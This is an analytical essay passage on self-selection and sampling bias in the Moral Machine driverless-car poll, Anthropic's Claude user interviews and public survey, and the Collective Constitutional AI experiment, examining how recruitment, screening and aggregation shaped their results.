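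One click among tens of millions, sent to researchers who made no cars, was very unlikely to change how any car behaved. But playing took only a few minutes and it was fun. Entertainment therefore did the work that duty does in an election, and the poll selected for people who enjoy moral puzzles and have time for them. Players' friends, who heard of the site when somebody shared a result, probably had similar tastes. (This is an inference from the design, since the researchers did not ask people why they came.)

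A person who plays for fun has no more reason than a voter to study the question first. Players could click a button to read who the characters in the picture were, and Awad and colleagues found that those who did showed stronger preferences. One would expect this if some of the other players were guessing.

### Who the players were

The published data contain 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Four months after launch, the researchers added an optional questionnaire about the players themselves. They based their analysis of personal traits on the 492,921 people who completed it. About 70% of respondents were men. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

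These figures describe people who chose to play and then agreed to answer questions about themselves. The second choice seems to have had little effect on the results, since Awad and colleagues found preferences of similar size and the same direction in the full data.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When choosing between a young group and an older one, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young, a split of roughly 75 to 25. The weakest preference, at 6 points, was for letting the car stay on course. There were so many answers that the margins of error were too narrow to draw on a chart, but those margins do not account for bias from players choosing whether to take part.

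To see how much the skew mattered, Awad and colleagues compared American players with the American Community Survey, a large census survey with 15 million records. They divided people by age (six bands), sex (two), income (five) and education (five), which makes 300 cells. Players filled 280 of these. The other 20 cells, which held just under 4% of the census sample, had no players at all, so the researchers dropped them. They then gave each player the weight

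weight = cell's share of the census sample / cell's share of the players.

For example, if men in their twenties with a degree and a middle income made up 4% of players but 1% of the public, each of them would get a weight of one quarter.

Weighting made little difference. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest of the nine, changed direction or rank, and the five strongest stayed almost the same.

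This is less reassuring than it sounds, because weighting can remove only the part of the covariance between participation and opinion that runs through the four traits, and those traits had little to do with how people answered. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly, so adjusting the mix of men and women could not have changed the results much. Weighting also couldn't adjust for the trait most likely to matter, an interest in dilemmas about whom to kill, because the census doesn't record it.

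Suppose that, within one cell, 20% of people enjoy such puzzles, and 90% of them would sacrifice one person to save several. Of the other 80%, only 60% would. True support in the cell is therefore 66%. If 5% of the puzzle lovers play and 0.25% of the others do, every 1,000 people include ten puzzle lovers who play and two others who do, and support among these players is 85%. All twelve players get the same weight, so weighting leaves the result at 85%. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes players resemble the non-players in their cell, which they call "a strong assumption". They add that they would have to repeat the exercise for the 129 other countries in their comparison.

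The other evidence comes from differences between countries. The more a country's culture differs from that of the United States, according to an established international survey, the more its players' answers differed from American players' answers (the correlation was 0.49). This is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random, but it doesn't show that players resemble their compatriots. If the poll attracted puzzle lovers, and puzzle lovers everywhere are keener than their neighbours on saving the larger number, every country's result would shift in the same direction and the pattern between countries would remain.

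Awad and colleagues also consider a different target population. The players may represent people who are keen on technology, are likely to have a view about driverless cars, and will be the first to buy one. That population might suit a carmaker doing market research, but it suits a regulator less well because the pedestrians in the pictures didn't choose to buy the car.

### From answers to a decision rule

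Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that a self-driving car facing an unavoidable crash could make the choice voters would make. Three of them had also worked on the Moral Machine, and the team used 18,254,285 comparisons from it, made by 1,303,778 players.

After collecting the answers, the next step is to learn a model of each voter. The system describes every possible outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male doctors die and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each voter i has a list of 23 weights, βᵢ, which record how much each feature counts for or against an outcome. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up gives the outcome's typical value to that voter, βᵢ·x. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model adds some random noise to each value. The chance that the voter prefers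 outcome x to outcome z is then

Φ(βᵢ·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two outcomes have equal value to the voter, the chance is 50%, and if x is better by one unit, it is 84%. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

A car with a split second to act can't consult 1.3 million models, so the system combines them in advance by taking a plain average of the weights:

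β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

In a crash, the car picks the available outcome with the highest value of β̄·x. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the combined model stands in for the voters. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support, would accept the same winner.

The average can favor an outcome that most players lean against. Suppose two outcomes differ in one respect, and three players value the difference at 1, −0.2 and −0.2. The average is 0.2, which favors the first player's preferred outcome, although the other two lean the opposite way. The first player would choose that outcome 84% of the time and the others 42% of the time each, for an average of 56%. Firm and consistent players therefore influence the average more than those who waver.

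The voting formula adds up the weights of only the N people who played the game. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the result as society's choice, with society "represented by the voters whose preferences were elicited". So "society" here means the people who enjoyed the game enough to play it. The system gives every player an equal say and does not correct for age or sex. In the example of the puzzle lovers, it would learn from the 85%.

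The tests of the system don't address this because they only compared models of players with each other. In two-way choices, the combined model agreed with a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time, and with ten options, 95.1% of the time. The individual models may also describe the players imperfectly. In tests on artificial voters whose true preferences were known, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Moral Machine players supplied about 14 each, from which the software had to estimate 23 weights. Later work improved the predictions by using information from other players to model each one, but it didn't measure the views of people who never visited the site.

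Noothigattu and colleagues concede that players may be poorly informed or may not think for long; in other words, that they may be rationally ignorant. They expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out in the average. Random mistakes do cancel, but if most players take the same shortcut, such as counting deaths and ignoring everything else, averaging preserves the resulting bias.

They contrast this with a project to allocate donated food in Pittsburgh, in which the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. In a group that small, each person had a real chance of affecting where the food went and already knew the subject from their work.

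### Forced choices

The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine gave respondents no way to say that a car should ignore age, sex or status. They put simplified versions of the questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, after excluding 647 who failed an attention check. Their participants came from an online panel, a list of people who have signed up to answer surveys for payment, and roughly matched each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity.

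Half the participants had to choose a side, as players did on the website, and they favoured the same groups as the players. This is the best available evidence on the Moral Machine's participation bias, and it suggests that self-selection did not reverse the main results in these two countries. It is weaker evidence of how strong the preferences are, because each question covered only one factor. It also can't rule out that people who join survey panels share some of the players' preferences.

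The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and this changed the results far more than the new sample had. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of people saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the third option wanted the car to treat the sexes equally.

Awad and colleagues argue in their reply that the third option was attractive partly because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. When Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex. Awad and colleagues also present unpublished data from 585,531 players who, after their session, could set a slider for each factor, with the middle meaning no preference. Players chose the middle most often for sex, fitness and social status, but they still favoured the young and people who were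 crossing legally.

The results of the two methods therefore agree that cars should not rank people by sex, fitness or status. They differ on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment. The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but only people who chose to play the game saw them, and each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices. The panel is a better guide to who holds the view, though the sliders may be a better way of asking. Some later researchers have accepted the criticism. For example, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of group discussions with an AI teammate, includes an option to treat all lives equally.

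### From a poll to a norm

Even a perfect poll would not show that a car ought to do what most people want. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad said the Moral Machine's purpose was purely descriptive, yet Awad was among those who proposed using its data to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about this change of purpose. They would consult their model of voters' preferences only if no technical measure could avoid the crash and no legal rule settled the matter, and they hope to add ethical principles that would take precedence over the model.

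Awad and colleagues make a more modest claim for the poll: officials who reject a popular preference should be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car kills a child. In 2017 a German government commission ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the players' wish to spare the young, but Awad and colleagues don't say that Germany should give way. Their advice is sensible, but predicting a backlash requires knowing what the public thinks, so even this use of the poll depends on how far players resemble everyone else. The researchers warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word, and in the accepted manuscript they hoped that it would prompt governments to hold inclusive consultations. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some scholars now favour combining the public's intuitions with expert judgement.

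No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full set of questions with a representative sample. Researchers have instead started using the original answers to test language models. *SimBench* (2025), which measures how well models imitate people, tells the model to answer as a user of the Moral Machine website, so it keeps to the population that the data describe. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models by how far their nine preferences are from the players' average, but it treats a small distance as agreement with human moral preferences in general.

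## Anthropic's interviews with its users and its survey of the public

The Moral Machine researchers knew little about how their players differed from people who never visited the site. Anthropic has better evidence about its own users. In December 2025 it interviewed about 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. Around the same time it surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, including people who never use AI, on the same subject. Researchers can use the survey to estimate how far off a study of the public would be if it included only users.

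Participants in the interviews and the survey had no decision to make, unlike the members of the public who wrote rules for a chatbot in Anthropic's 2023 experiment. Anthropic says its interviews help shape how it builds Claude and it shares the findings with policymakers, but a single interview was very unlikely to affect Claude's development or policymakers' decisions.

### An invitation to every user

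For one week, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

One participant saved the conversation and published it in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The invitation appeared as a pop-up in the Claude desktop app, and the interviewer said the conversation would take 10 to 15 minutes. The participant, who writes software at a startup, had read about the interviewer a few days earlier and wanted to know what it was like. One person's motives prove little about the other 80,507, but curiosity is the kind of reason we would expect from the calculus of voting when p and q are both tiny. The pop-up reached only people who opened the app that week, so frequent users were more likely to see it.

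The interviewer worked from a fixed list of questions and made up its own follow-ups. It asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers, giving each person one main hope and every concern they raised. The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. The most common concern was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Overall, 67% of interviewees viewed AI positively.

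Anthropic explains why these figures may be too positive. The interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. Anthropic also left out people who didn't answer the question about concerns. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports 112,846 responses before filtering, which would mean that Anthropic dropped 29% of them.

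Anthropic's follow-up analysis, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), adds two more limits. Only people with personal accounts could take part, which presumably excludes those who use Claude solely through an employer's account. The interviewer also didn't ask directly about occupation or career stage, so Claude inferred both from passing remarks, and could infer career stage for only about half the interviewees.

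About 23,000 interviewees lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, so the worldwide figures lean heavily towards rich countries. This has a limited effect on the share with a negative view of AI, which ranged only from 24% in sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe. Any weighting of the regions would give a worldwide share between those two numbers. But reweighting can't correct for the absence of people in each region who don't use Claude.

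### A survey with quotas

The polling company YouGov carried out the other exercise, the Anthropic Public Record, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the results the following June. The 51,993 respondents were Americans aged 16 and over from YouGov's online panel. Panel members are paid, so even those with no particular interest in AI have a reason to respond.

YouGov surveyed each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico separately, aiming for about 1,000 people in most of them and 500 in six. Within each, it set quotas for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. It did not always reach its target sample sizes, and totals ranged from 232 in Alaska to 1,902 in New York.

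This design gives small states far more respondents per resident than large ones, so the published figures are weighted to match census totals for state and the four quota traits. Weighting also makes the results less precise, because they depend more on the respondents with large weights. A simple random sample of 51,993 would have a margin of error of about 0.43 percentage points. Anthropic reports 0.6 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 27,000 would have.

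### What asking only heavy users would miss

Daily users of AI are less worried than the public about losing jobs to it and about "cognitive dependency", Anthropic's term for becoming unable to think without AI. The two groups hardly differ on whether the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI.

| | Daily users | Everyone surveyed | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about job loss | 54% | 64% | 70% |
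| Worried about dependency | 46% | 56% | 62% |
| Want government involvement | 74% | 71% | – |

(In the first two rows, daily users are people who use AI every day at work. In the third, they are the 6% of Americans who use it every day both at work and in their personal lives. The non-users in the second row are people who never use AI at work.)

A survey of daily users alone would therefore have understated both worries by 10 points and overstated support for government involvement by 3. As the covariance formula implies, the same sample would represent the public poorly on one opinion and well on another.

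People who use AI daily for both work and personal life trust AI companies more than the public does, and they are much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. Only 15% of all respondents trust AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used. If Anthropic had asked only heavy users, the results would have been most skewed in its favor on the questions where its interests were most at stake. It couldn't have detected this bias from those users' answers alone, however many it collected.

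The heaviest users of AI may worry less about it because using it calms people or because calm people take it up. The difference doesn't affect measurements of opinion today, but it matters a great deal for predicting opinion in a few years. If experience reduces worry, public opinion should move toward that of the heaviest users as more people use AI. If the heaviest users were less worried to begin with, later adopters may stay worried. Anthropic suggests that the heaviest users may show where mainstream opinion is going, but thinks their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. Nearly two-thirds of them like to try new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, but later waves that questioned the same people again could.

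The gap between users and the public should shrink as more people become users. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The error from asking only users is the difference between users and non-users multiplied by the non-users' share of the population. With a difference of 16 points, as in the table's first row, that error would have been 7.7 points in early 2025 and 5.6 points by May 2026. This assumes that every user answers. If mostly enthusiasts respond, the sample will not represent users either.

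### Comparing the two exercises directly

About 25% of North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy as a concern, while 64% of survey respondents were worried about job loss. Most of this gap comes from the way Anthropic asked, so it doesn't show that Claude users are far less worried than other people. Survey respondents went through a list of 20 possible harms, and anyone at least "somewhat worried" counted as worried, whereas interviewees had to bring up jobs themselves.

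The survey's daily users saw the same list as everyone else, which helps separate the two effects. Their figure is 10 points below the public's and 29 points above the interviewees'. If Claude users are much like other daily users, about a quarter of the gap is due to who answered and the rest to the questions. In Bigman and Gray's study of driverless cars, adding a third option also changed the answers more than recruiting a different sample did.

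Interviews with users alone can also suggest the wrong pattern. Non-users worry most in the survey, but extending the trend in the interviews to people whom AI has not sped up would predict that they worry least. Among interviewees whom AI had not slowed down, those who reported the biggest gains in speed were the most likely to think that AI threatened their own job.

Both patterns can hold at once. Getting more out of AI may make a user more nervous, even if users as a group are calmer than non-users. The measures also differ, since the interview measure is about the interviewee's own job and the survey measure is about job loss more generally. But no analysis of the interviews could have uncovered the difference between users and non-users.

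### What 81,000 answers are worth

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how to compare a large sample of volunteers with a small random one. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) starts from the same idea as the earlier formula, bias = Cov(r, y) / r̄, but replaces each person's probability of taking part with whether they took part. R is 1 for everyone who answered and 0 for everyone else, and f is the fraction of the population that answered.

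The covariance between R and an opinion is their correlation, ρ, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of the opinion and dividing by the average of R, which is f, gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The first factor measures how strongly people's opinions correlate with whether they answer, the second how much of the population is missing from the sample, and the third how much people disagree. The identity is exact for any sample, random or not, as long as people report their views accurately. They don't always do so, as OpenAI's survey on model behaviour illustrates.

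A simple random sample of m people from a large population has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error above shows how large a random sample would be just as accurate:

m ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²).

Suppose someone used 81,000 answers to describe a billion AI users, so that f is 0.000081. Nobody has measured ρ for the interviews, and nobody could measure it from the interviews alone, because R is 1 for everyone in them. The two correlations below are assumptions.

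| Assumed correlation | Equivalent random sample | Error if opinion is evenly split | Response rate of one side relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 3 people | 28 points | 3.5 times |
| 0.001 | about 80 people | 5.6 points | 1.25 times |

Treating the 81,000 answers as a random sample would give a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way a larger sample of volunteers makes people more confident in an answer that is no closer to the truth.

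Correlations this close to zero are still sizable for a sample like this. When only 81 people in a million answer and opinion is evenly split, ρ can't exceed 0.009, and it reaches that level only if every respondent is on the same side. A correlation of 0.005 is therefore a severe distortion. It is close to the correlation Meng found for Trump voters in a survey about the 2016 election, but that survey dealt with a different subject and recruited people differently, so the number may not carry over. The second row of the table requires much less distortion. If people who like AI were 25% more likely than others to accept the invitation, 81,000 interviews would be as informative as about 80 random ones.

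The ratio of response rates is also a better guide than ρ when populations differ in size. Meng derives a "Law of Large Populations", under which, if ρ stays the same, the error of a non-random sample relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population. But if opinion is evenly split and one side is 25% more likely to respond, the error is 5.6 points whether the population is a million or a billion, and ρ shrinks as the fraction who respond shrinks. A value of ρ taken from one survey can therefore be badly wrong for another.

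The Public Record allows a similar calculation without assuming a correlation. Asking only daily users about job loss would produce an error of 10 points when the true figure is 64%. A random sample of 23 people would typically be as accurate. On government involvement, the error is 3 points, about what a random sample of 230 people would typically produce. Getting answers from every daily user in the country would not reduce either error.

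Large errors of this kind occur in practice. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two 2021 surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. A non-random survey with about 25,000 respondents at a time overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points. A more carefully designed survey with about 2,700 respondents was off by 14 percentage points.

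### What the interviews can establish

These calculations concern percentages for a whole population, but Anthropic conducted the interviews to learn what people who already use AI hope for and why, not to measure the general public. A conversation has advantages for that purpose. Many interviewees first said they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about leaving work on time or cooking with their mother. Survey respondents, who chose from a list of 17 hopes, had no chance to explain this.

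Self-selection also does little to weaken the claim that something happens at all. A Ukrainian user who cannot speak described building a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk to friends, and a South Korean user described losing a friend after confiding in Claude instead. If the accounts are true, these things happened, regardless of who else ignored the pop-up, but the interviews can't show how common they are.

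Claims about which opinions go together fall somewhere in between. Anthropic found that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, and it found weaker links between four other pairs of benefits and harms. Talkative people mention more of everything, which would produce such links even if hopes and fears were unrelated. Anthropic answers a similar objection, that the order of its questions created the links, by noting that their strength varies a good deal between pairs. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the links would be equally strong among people who tried Claude and gave it up.

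### The survey's margin of error

The Public Record is much better suited to measuring public opinion, but its margin of error of 0.6 points covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which panel members responded. It doesn't account for differences between people who join a survey panel and people of the same age, gender, education, ethnicity and state who don't.

Meng's identity applies here too. For a weighted sample, the error is

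ρ × √((1 − f + v)/f) × σ,

where ρ is now the correlation that remains after weighting, and v measures how unequal the weights are (the square of their standard deviation divided by their mean). The published margin implies that v is about 0.95. There are roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, so a leftover correlation of 0.0005, which is again an assumption, would shift an evenly split result by 2.5 points. That is four times the stated margin.

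YouGov also ran the survey that supplied Meng's election data, and most of its respondents came from online panels. Using only respondents who had definitely voted, Meng calculated conventional 95% confidence intervals for each candidate's share in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. The intervals for Hillary Clinton contained the true result in 26 of the 51 places, and those for Donald Trump in only three. Meng left out the survey weights to study who responds, so the weighted estimates published from such a panel should be more accurate.

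Weighted surveys can still be wrong by more than their margins of error. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compares 34 German surveys with a benchmark for COVID-19 vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. The difference was larger than sampling error could explain in 29 of them, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points. Vaccination may be unusually hard to measure by survey, since people who follow official advice are probably also more willing to answer surveys.

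An online panel for a survey about AI may include too many people who are comfortable with technology. Anthropic describes its survey population as internet users, though it weights the sample to match all residents, and it didn't set a quota for AI use. If the sample had 10 percentage points too many daily AI users and 10 too few non-users, it would understate worry about job loss by 1.6 points. That error would be minor for most purposes and far smaller than the 10-point error from surveying only daily users.

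A probability-based panel reduces this risk because the organisers pick people at random instead of accepting whoever signs up. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used such a panel to ask 1,320 American adults about AI. Its margin of error would be 2.7 points even if everyone invited had answered and all answers had equal weight. On that generous assumption, the Public Record would still be more accurate than the panel survey as long as its remaining bias were below about 1.3 points. The Public Record can also give figures for each state, which a sample of 1,320 is too small to provide.

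## Collective Constitutional AI: a paid sample writes rules for a chatbot

In 2023, two years before its interviews and survey, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the resulting rules. Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe the model was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

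Constitutional AI is a training method that Anthropic had already developed for its chatbot Claude. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A grader model then picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and training pushes the chatbot towards similar responses. Anthropic employees had chosen Claude's principles, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Roose (2023) reports in *A Collective Constitution for AI (artificial intelligence)* that having that much power made some people at the company uncomfortable.

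### Recruiting people who already followed AI

Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the organisers of the experiment considered advertising on social media, contacting people they knew, and spreading the word through groups such as Black in AI. All of these would have attracted people interested in the subject. The organisers instead hired a survey company, PureSpectrum, to recruit a sample of 1,002 people that matched US adults by age, gender, income and geography. PureSpectrum's tools did not let them balance the sample by race.

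Survey companies usually reward people for each survey they complete, but the published accounts don't state what these participants received. A reward can bring in people with little interest in AI, as in Anthropic's later survey, but the organisers gave up much of that advantage by screening participants. People had to report that they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months.

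Huang and colleagues added the screen because, in pilots without it, some people submitted statements that had nothing to do with AI, including a rambling one about going on vacation. They had tried other ways of teaching participants about the subject, but the problem remained, as one would expect from rational ignorance.

Anthropic describes the people who wrote off-topic statements as confused, while an appendix to the paper calls such submissions "spammy". A confused person might have given a useful answer after a better explanation, but a person typing anything to collect a reward would not. The screen removed both. (OpenAI's later survey provides better evidence on how carefully paid participants answer.)

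Huang and colleagues assumed the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much easier test than having both discussed it and read about it, and they don't report how many people failed the screen.

Suppose 30% of adults would pass the screen, and 80% of them want a chatbot to answer controversial questions frankly, compared with 60% of everyone else. Support among all adults would be 66%, but the experiment would find 80%. Quotas for age, gender, income and geography wouldn't solve this, because the organisers would fill every quota with people who had passed the screen. A 70-year-old who discusses ChatGPT with friends counts towards the quota for older people, but may have little in common with 70-year-olds who have never thought about it.

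### Voting on statements and writing them

Participants used Polis, an open-source website for collecting opinions from large groups. Polis shows short statements, and people click "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". They can also add their own statements for others to vote on. Participants in this experiment didn't discuss the statements with each other.

The organisers supplied 21 "seed" statements as examples because participants in pilots without them had often been unsure what to write. They also changed Polis so that people had to cast 30 votes before writing anything, which reduced the number of repetitive and nonsensical statements. The requirement also made writing take longer, so people with spare time or something they particularly wanted to add probably wrote a larger share of the statements.

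Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 1.1 statements and 38 votes per person. The published average is 34 votes, perhaps because it includes people whom the organisers later removed as invalid. These averages don't show how evenly people contributed. The average for statements would be about the same if nearly everyone wrote one or if 100 people wrote about eleven each and the other 900 wrote none. The published accounts don't give the distribution, but Huang and colleagues released anonymised data that others could use to calculate it.

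A sample that is balanced at recruitment can easily become unbalanced when participants write statements. Suppose that half the participants wrote an average of 1.8 statements each and the other half 0.45. The total would still be about 1,127, but the first half would have written 80% of them. Quotas applied to the sample, and nothing ensured that the people who wrote the statements also matched the population.

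Balanced voting can't fully make up for unbalanced writing, because people can approve only what somebody has proposed. Imagine that the sample includes 50 night-shift workers. Each one who writes has a 5% chance of mentioning a need that the other participants would support if they saw it. If half of the workers write, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 72%.

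If only a tenth of them write, the chance falls to 22%. The voters are the same people in both cases.

The experiment's best-known result shows that a few people who write statements can influence the outcome in a way that a single vote hardly could. Neither Anthropic's constitution nor the seed statements mentioned disability. Participants wrote that AI should be accessible to disabled people, and Roose reports that the group overwhelmingly agreed. Only three statements on the subject remained after moderators deleted duplicates, so more people may have raised it. Those three statements became one of the 75 principles.

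### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

CIP moderated the statements on its own, using criteria that it and Anthropic had agreed in advance. It removed those that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and rewrote some to make them usable, leaving 275. Many of the removed statements were presumably repetitive or meaningless, but some clearly expressed what a participant wanted. For instance, CIP removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution could not give the model a way to do so, which may be a good reason to leave it out of training.

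To choose among the 275, the organisers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software arranged participants on a map so that people who voted alike were close together, and then divided them into groups. It found two. The score for a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B),

where each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. If 99% of one group agrees but only half of the other does, the score is about 0.5. The organisers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which requires agreement of about 85% in each group if the two groups agree equally.

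Statements needed much more than majority support to pass, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A statement with 70% support in both groups would score only 0.49 and fail. Multiplying the two groups' levels of support protects a minority that is large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group, but it gives no special protection to twenty people scattered across both groups or to the people who failed the screen.

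A vote of "pass / unsure" lowers the score as much as a vote against, because the formula counts only agreement. A statement on an unfamiliar subject can therefore fail even if nobody opposes it. This favours rules that people can judge without learning anything first.

The organisers also chose the cut-off mainly to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, rather than to reflect public opinion. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. They wanted the two documents to be comparable and worried that training might fail on a constitution very different from Anthropic's.

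The 38,252 votes were spread over 275 statements, an average of at most about 139 votes each. If these came equally from both groups and 85% of each group agreed, the score's margin of error would be about 0.10. The median score was 0.70, very close to the cut-off, so chance probably decided whether many statements with scores near the median were included.

The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Ten statements about objectivity, for example, became four principles. Merging kept an idea from gaining extra weight just because many people had written it down, but that repetition may have shown how much people cared. Anthropic was unsure whether merging was the right choice.

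Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seed statements made a material difference, because there were so many other statements. But comparing the lists shows that nine of the 21 seeds are in the final constitution, either reworded or merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic's post cites one of these five, about the human rights to freedom and equality, as an example of a public principle that resembles the company's. Participants approved it by vote, but its inclusion isn't evidence that they thought of it independently.

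### How the two constitutions differ

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both the public's constitution and the company's, and estimates that about half of their concepts overlap. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. It also tends to describe what the model should do, while the company's 58 principles more often describe what it should avoid.

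Some of the public principles are too vague to settle much. One asks for the response with "the most good qualities", and another for the one that is "most acceptable". Almost anyone can agree with these, which helps them pass a test based on consensus. None of the eight seeds that the organisers had marked as potentially controversial passed, including one that put the common good before individual rights and another that did roughly the reverse. (A different rule about conspiracy theories did get in.)

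Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". That may be true of general principles, but they also acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. For example, people who want a chatbot to be both honest and kind may disagree about what it should tell someone who has written a bad novel. The experiment didn't ask participants to resolve such conflicts and left the trade-offs to the model.

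The choice of target population also affected the content of the public constitution. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, while the public one has none. The seed statement in favour of respecting non-Western perspectives fell below the cut-off for inclusion. People outside the United States could not vote, although the model's behaviour would affect them too.

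### What the new rules changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Raters talked to both and chose the responses they preferred. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess.

| | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
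| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The two models were about equally capable. The company's version scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, but that corresponds to winning only about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call the difference barely significant. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, where its emphasis on accessibility may have helped.

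The public model's answers to political survey questions were less like Americans' answers than the company model's were, by two to three points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model had learned to be impartial and so declined to give opinions more often. If so, the model could be doing what participants asked for even though its answers resemble theirs less.

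These tests don't measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted more than a year later that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow particular principles. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it says was probably a mistake, because some public principles had little to do with them. (Other researchers later used the 75 principles as a test in work on choosing raters by lottery.)

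### The missing comparison

CIP called the experiment a success and described the participants as a representative group of Americans. The experiment shows that about 1,000 people from outside the company can write rules that work in training, and that their rules differ from the company's. Neither finding requires the participants to be representative. Ten disability lawyers, for example, might also have written a constitution that reduced bias against disabled people.

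To find out whether the screen mattered, organisers could recruit a second sample with the same quotas but no screen, give its members more help, and put them through the same process. They would also need a second screened sample, because even two groups recruited in the same way would produce somewhat different lists, especially with so many statements near the cut-off. If the unscreened list differed from the two screened lists by more than those differed from each other, the screen would probably be the reason.

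Liane Lovitt, who worked on the experiment at Anthropic, told Roose that the company hoped to study how changing "who the public is" changes the constitution. Researchers can use the existing data to answer a narrower question, whether frequent writers voted differently from everyone else. Huang and colleagues did not break the results down by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for any group. These are reasonable concerns, but without a breakdown readers cannot see whether older or poorer participants, for example, wrote their share of the statements.

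### What became of public input

Anthropic drew on the experiment when it added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of Claude, its main product, according to the Claude 3 model card published in March 2024.

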